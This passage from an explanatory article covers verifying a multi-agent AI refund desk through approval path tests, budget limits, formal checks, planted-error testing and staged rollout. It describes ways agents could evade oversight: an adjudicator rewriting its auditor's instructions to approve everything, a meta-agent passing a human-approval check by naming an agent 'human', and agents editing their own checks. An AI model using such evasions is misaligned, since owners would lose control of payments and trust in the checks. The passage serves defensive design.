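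A program can test this in three steps:

1. Find the approvers that neither the adjudicator nor the payer controls.
2. Remove them from the workflow.
3. Search for a path from the message to the payment. If one remains, the design fails.

The auditor is the candidate's only approver, and the adjudicator controls it. The program therefore has nothing to remove and finds this path:

message → intake agent → adjudicator → auditor → payer → payment

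The adjudicator can change the auditor's instructions to "approve all proposals". Someone reading the diagram would probably still approve the path, because it goes through an auditor.

One possible repair is to have the auditor report to the manager. The design would then pass the test, because the manager neither requests nor pays refunds. But the manager could still rewrite the instructions of the adjudicator, the auditor and the payer, and so cause a wrong payment by itself. NIST similarly advises that staff who administer access should not also administer audits. It is better for the auditor to report to the owner, who also sets its budget. The program can now remove the auditor and the owner, and the longest remaining path ends before the payer:

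message → intake agent → adjudicator

AuthorityLens offers another way to see the improvement, by finding the smallest groups of participants that can bring about each outcome. In a bank example, a case handler with direct access to payments can act alone to compensate a client, but if a reviewer must approve the payment, the smallest group has two members. If a manager counts as able to act through its subordinates, the manager of the refund desk could originally send a refund alone, but would also need the auditor after the repair.

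Lists of what a system can do may hide this difference. The coding assistant Codex could produce 597 of the 599 outcomes in its approval modes and all 599 with full access, but the share it could produce alone rose from 53% to 100%. Adding agents doesn't necessarily spread authority. Shaojin Chen and colleagues found that sub-agents in Codex had the same authority as the main agent, so they could also act alone.

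Xavier and colleagues offer a similar path test for human approval, but it is optional, and their basic check only confirms that the workflow has a human step somewhere. In LangGraph, a popular framework, their tool recognises such a step by the word "human" in its name, so a meta-agent could presumably pass the check by putting that word in an ordinary agent's name. They found no human step in 10 of the 18 workflows they tested, but they had written the workflows themselves and included typical faults, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is. It does occur in practice, since one of the faults APSIS found was a workflow that returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer.

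Rules about the order of events need careful wording. One of Xavier and colleagues' sample policies requires approval after a deployment, and by their definition it is violated only when a second deployment occurs with no approval since the first. Under a similar rule for refunds, the payer could send a refund first and get approval later, or never get it for the last refund of the day. The path test avoids this because it requires the approver to come before the payment.

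### Budgets and growth

The agents' budgets must fit within the owner's limit, but

30 + 20 + 40 + 25 + 15 = 130 > 100.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) recommends a reserve, typically 10% to 15% of the total, for coordination and unexpected costs. The owner could give the manager and the intake agent $15 each, the adjudicator $30, the auditor $20 and the payer $10. That adds up to $90 and leaves $10 in reserve.

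The program should also reject negative budgets. Budgets of $150 and −$50 add up to $100, but the first agent could spend the whole $150. *Concordat* (2026) takes a sub-agent's allowance out of its parent's so that nobody can spend the same money twice, but an early version accepted negative amounts. A parent with $15 could give a sub-agent −$50 and end up with $65.

The specification forbids agents to create others, but the owner might want to allow helpers in a busy week. Suppose each agent may have up to four sub-agents and the tree may extend three levels below the manager. The manager's part of the organisation can then contain at most

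1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents.

The auditor is outside this part. If each agent gets three attempts, one request can lead to at most 3 × 85 = 255 runs.

This is only true if each agent gets three attempts in total for the whole request. If the count resets whenever an agent's parent retries, each of the manager's 3 runs can start 4 sub-agents with 3 runs each, which makes 36 runs on the second level, 432 on the third and 5,184 on the fourth. The maximum is 5,655 runs instead of 255. At 2 cents a run, one request could cost $113, more than the monthly budget.

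*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a check that prevents this before any model runs. At every agent,

the agent's own cost + the budgets of its sub-agents ≤ the agent's budget,

and retries use up the same budget. However many helpers the manager creates, they and the manager together cannot spend more than the manager's $15. This relies on the software to stop an agent whose money has run out. The payment service still has to enforce the $500 and $2,000 limits.

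### What a sound structure leaves open

The repaired design passes all five checks, but they don't show that the specification is right, because a program can only compare the design with what the owner wrote. The specification still leaves unclear whether two $300 refunds on one order break the $500 limit. The checks also cover only the links in the design, so they would miss two agents that exchange messages through a shared file.

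More powerful methods can check every possible sequence of events. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify, which treats the language model's answers as unpredictable and checks the program around it. For example, if the software refuses every payment that lacks an approval, it does so whatever the adjudicator writes.

The difficulty is the number of possible situations, which the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists as a common limitation. If one request can be in 10 states, ten requests can be in ten billion combinations of states. Checking each request separately avoids this, but the $2,000 daily limit depends on all of them together. It is easier to have the payment service add up the day's refunds.

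*Lean4Agent* (2026) describes workflows in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs, and verifies that their steps fit together under stated assumptions. On hard programming problems and a second set of tasks, workflows that passed verification did 11.94% better on average than those that failed. This may be because clear workflows are easier to verify and to follow. The proofs depend on the assumptions, so if one of them is that the auditor recognises a false claim, somebody still has to test whether it does.

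### Testing with planted errors

If the auditor's instructions included the sentence "Trust the adjudicator when it sounds confident", the design would still pass every check so far, but the auditor might approve almost anything. To find such faults, the owner has to run the desk with a test account and see where the money goes.

Ordinary requests hardly test the auditor. If the adjudicator is wrong in 2% of cases, 300 requests will produce only about six errors for the auditor to catch. The owner should plant errors in the proposals that reach the auditor, such as a refund of $450 for an item that cost $45, a second refund for the same item, or a receipt from another customer's order. The test should also include honest requests. It fails if any wrong payment leaves the account.

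As in a search, the cases must be held out from the meta-agent, and the owner needs new ones after each repair.

Suppose the desk handles 300 planted errors without a single wrong payment. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

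With one failure in 300, the bound would be about 1.6%. To get it down to 0.1%, the owner would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

A 1% failure rate may be acceptable here. If 20 of each week's 400 requests led to errors like these, and 1% of those errors ended in a wrong payment, the desk would make about ten wrong payments a year, worth at most about $5,000 in total. A desk that paid larger refunds would need a stricter test.

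The bound applies only to cases like those tested. If none of the planted errors involved a forged receipt, the result gives no assurance about forged receipts. Dishonest customers will also look for whatever works and repeat it. The cases must be independent too. If the owner wrote 30 errors and had a model reword each one ten times, the desk might handle all ten versions of an error the same way. There would then be only 30 independent tests, and the bound would be almost 10%.

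### Review, trial and repetition

Before the desk handles real money, a person should read what has changed since the last version that somebody read in full. For the repaired candidate, the list is short:

```
auditor reports to     adjudicator → owner
payer's powers         removed: create agents
rejected proposals     no limit → 3 attempts, then the owner
total of budgets       $130 → $90, plus $10 in reserve
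```

The owner should also consider how many cases these changes will send them. If the auditor rejects 10% of 400 proposals a week and the adjudicator keeps repeating its mistakes, the owner will receive 40 cases a week and may not have time to read them.

The next step is a two-week trial in which the payment service could limit refunds to $50 each and $200 a day. The desk could then lose no more than $2,800, compared with $28,000 under the full limits. Larger refunds would still go to the owner, so the trial would provide little evidence about how the desk handles them. The owner could raise the limits in steps.

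During the trial, the owner should practise stopping the desk and going back to the previous version. Zhu recommends setting a rule in advance for whether an action already under way finishes or stops when an agent loses its access. Recovering money from a customer is difficult, so the payment service could hold each refund for a day to give the owner time to cancel it.

Restoring the old organisation also needs practice. In Paperclip, an owner can restore an archived company but not a deleted one. By default, an export includes only the company and its agents, so a backup made this way would lack the skills and tasks. If the owner imports the old version into the existing company, the default setting renames agents whose names clash, which could leave the desk with two payers.

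The owner should repeat the checks after each reorganisation. Xavier and colleagues warn that their results no longer hold if the workflow changes while it is running. The structural checks are quick to repeat. Xavier and colleagues' checks took about a tenth of a second for a graph of 5,000 nodes, and APSIS typically takes 0.7 seconds per workflow. The software can therefore run them automatically and reject any design that fails, provided the meta-agent cannot edit the checks.

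The owner should also run a new round of planted errors whenever the instructions or the model change. At 10 cents a case, 300 cases cost $30, almost a third of the desk's monthly budget. The owner should budget for testing separately, and could have the meta-agent collect minor changes into one revision a month.
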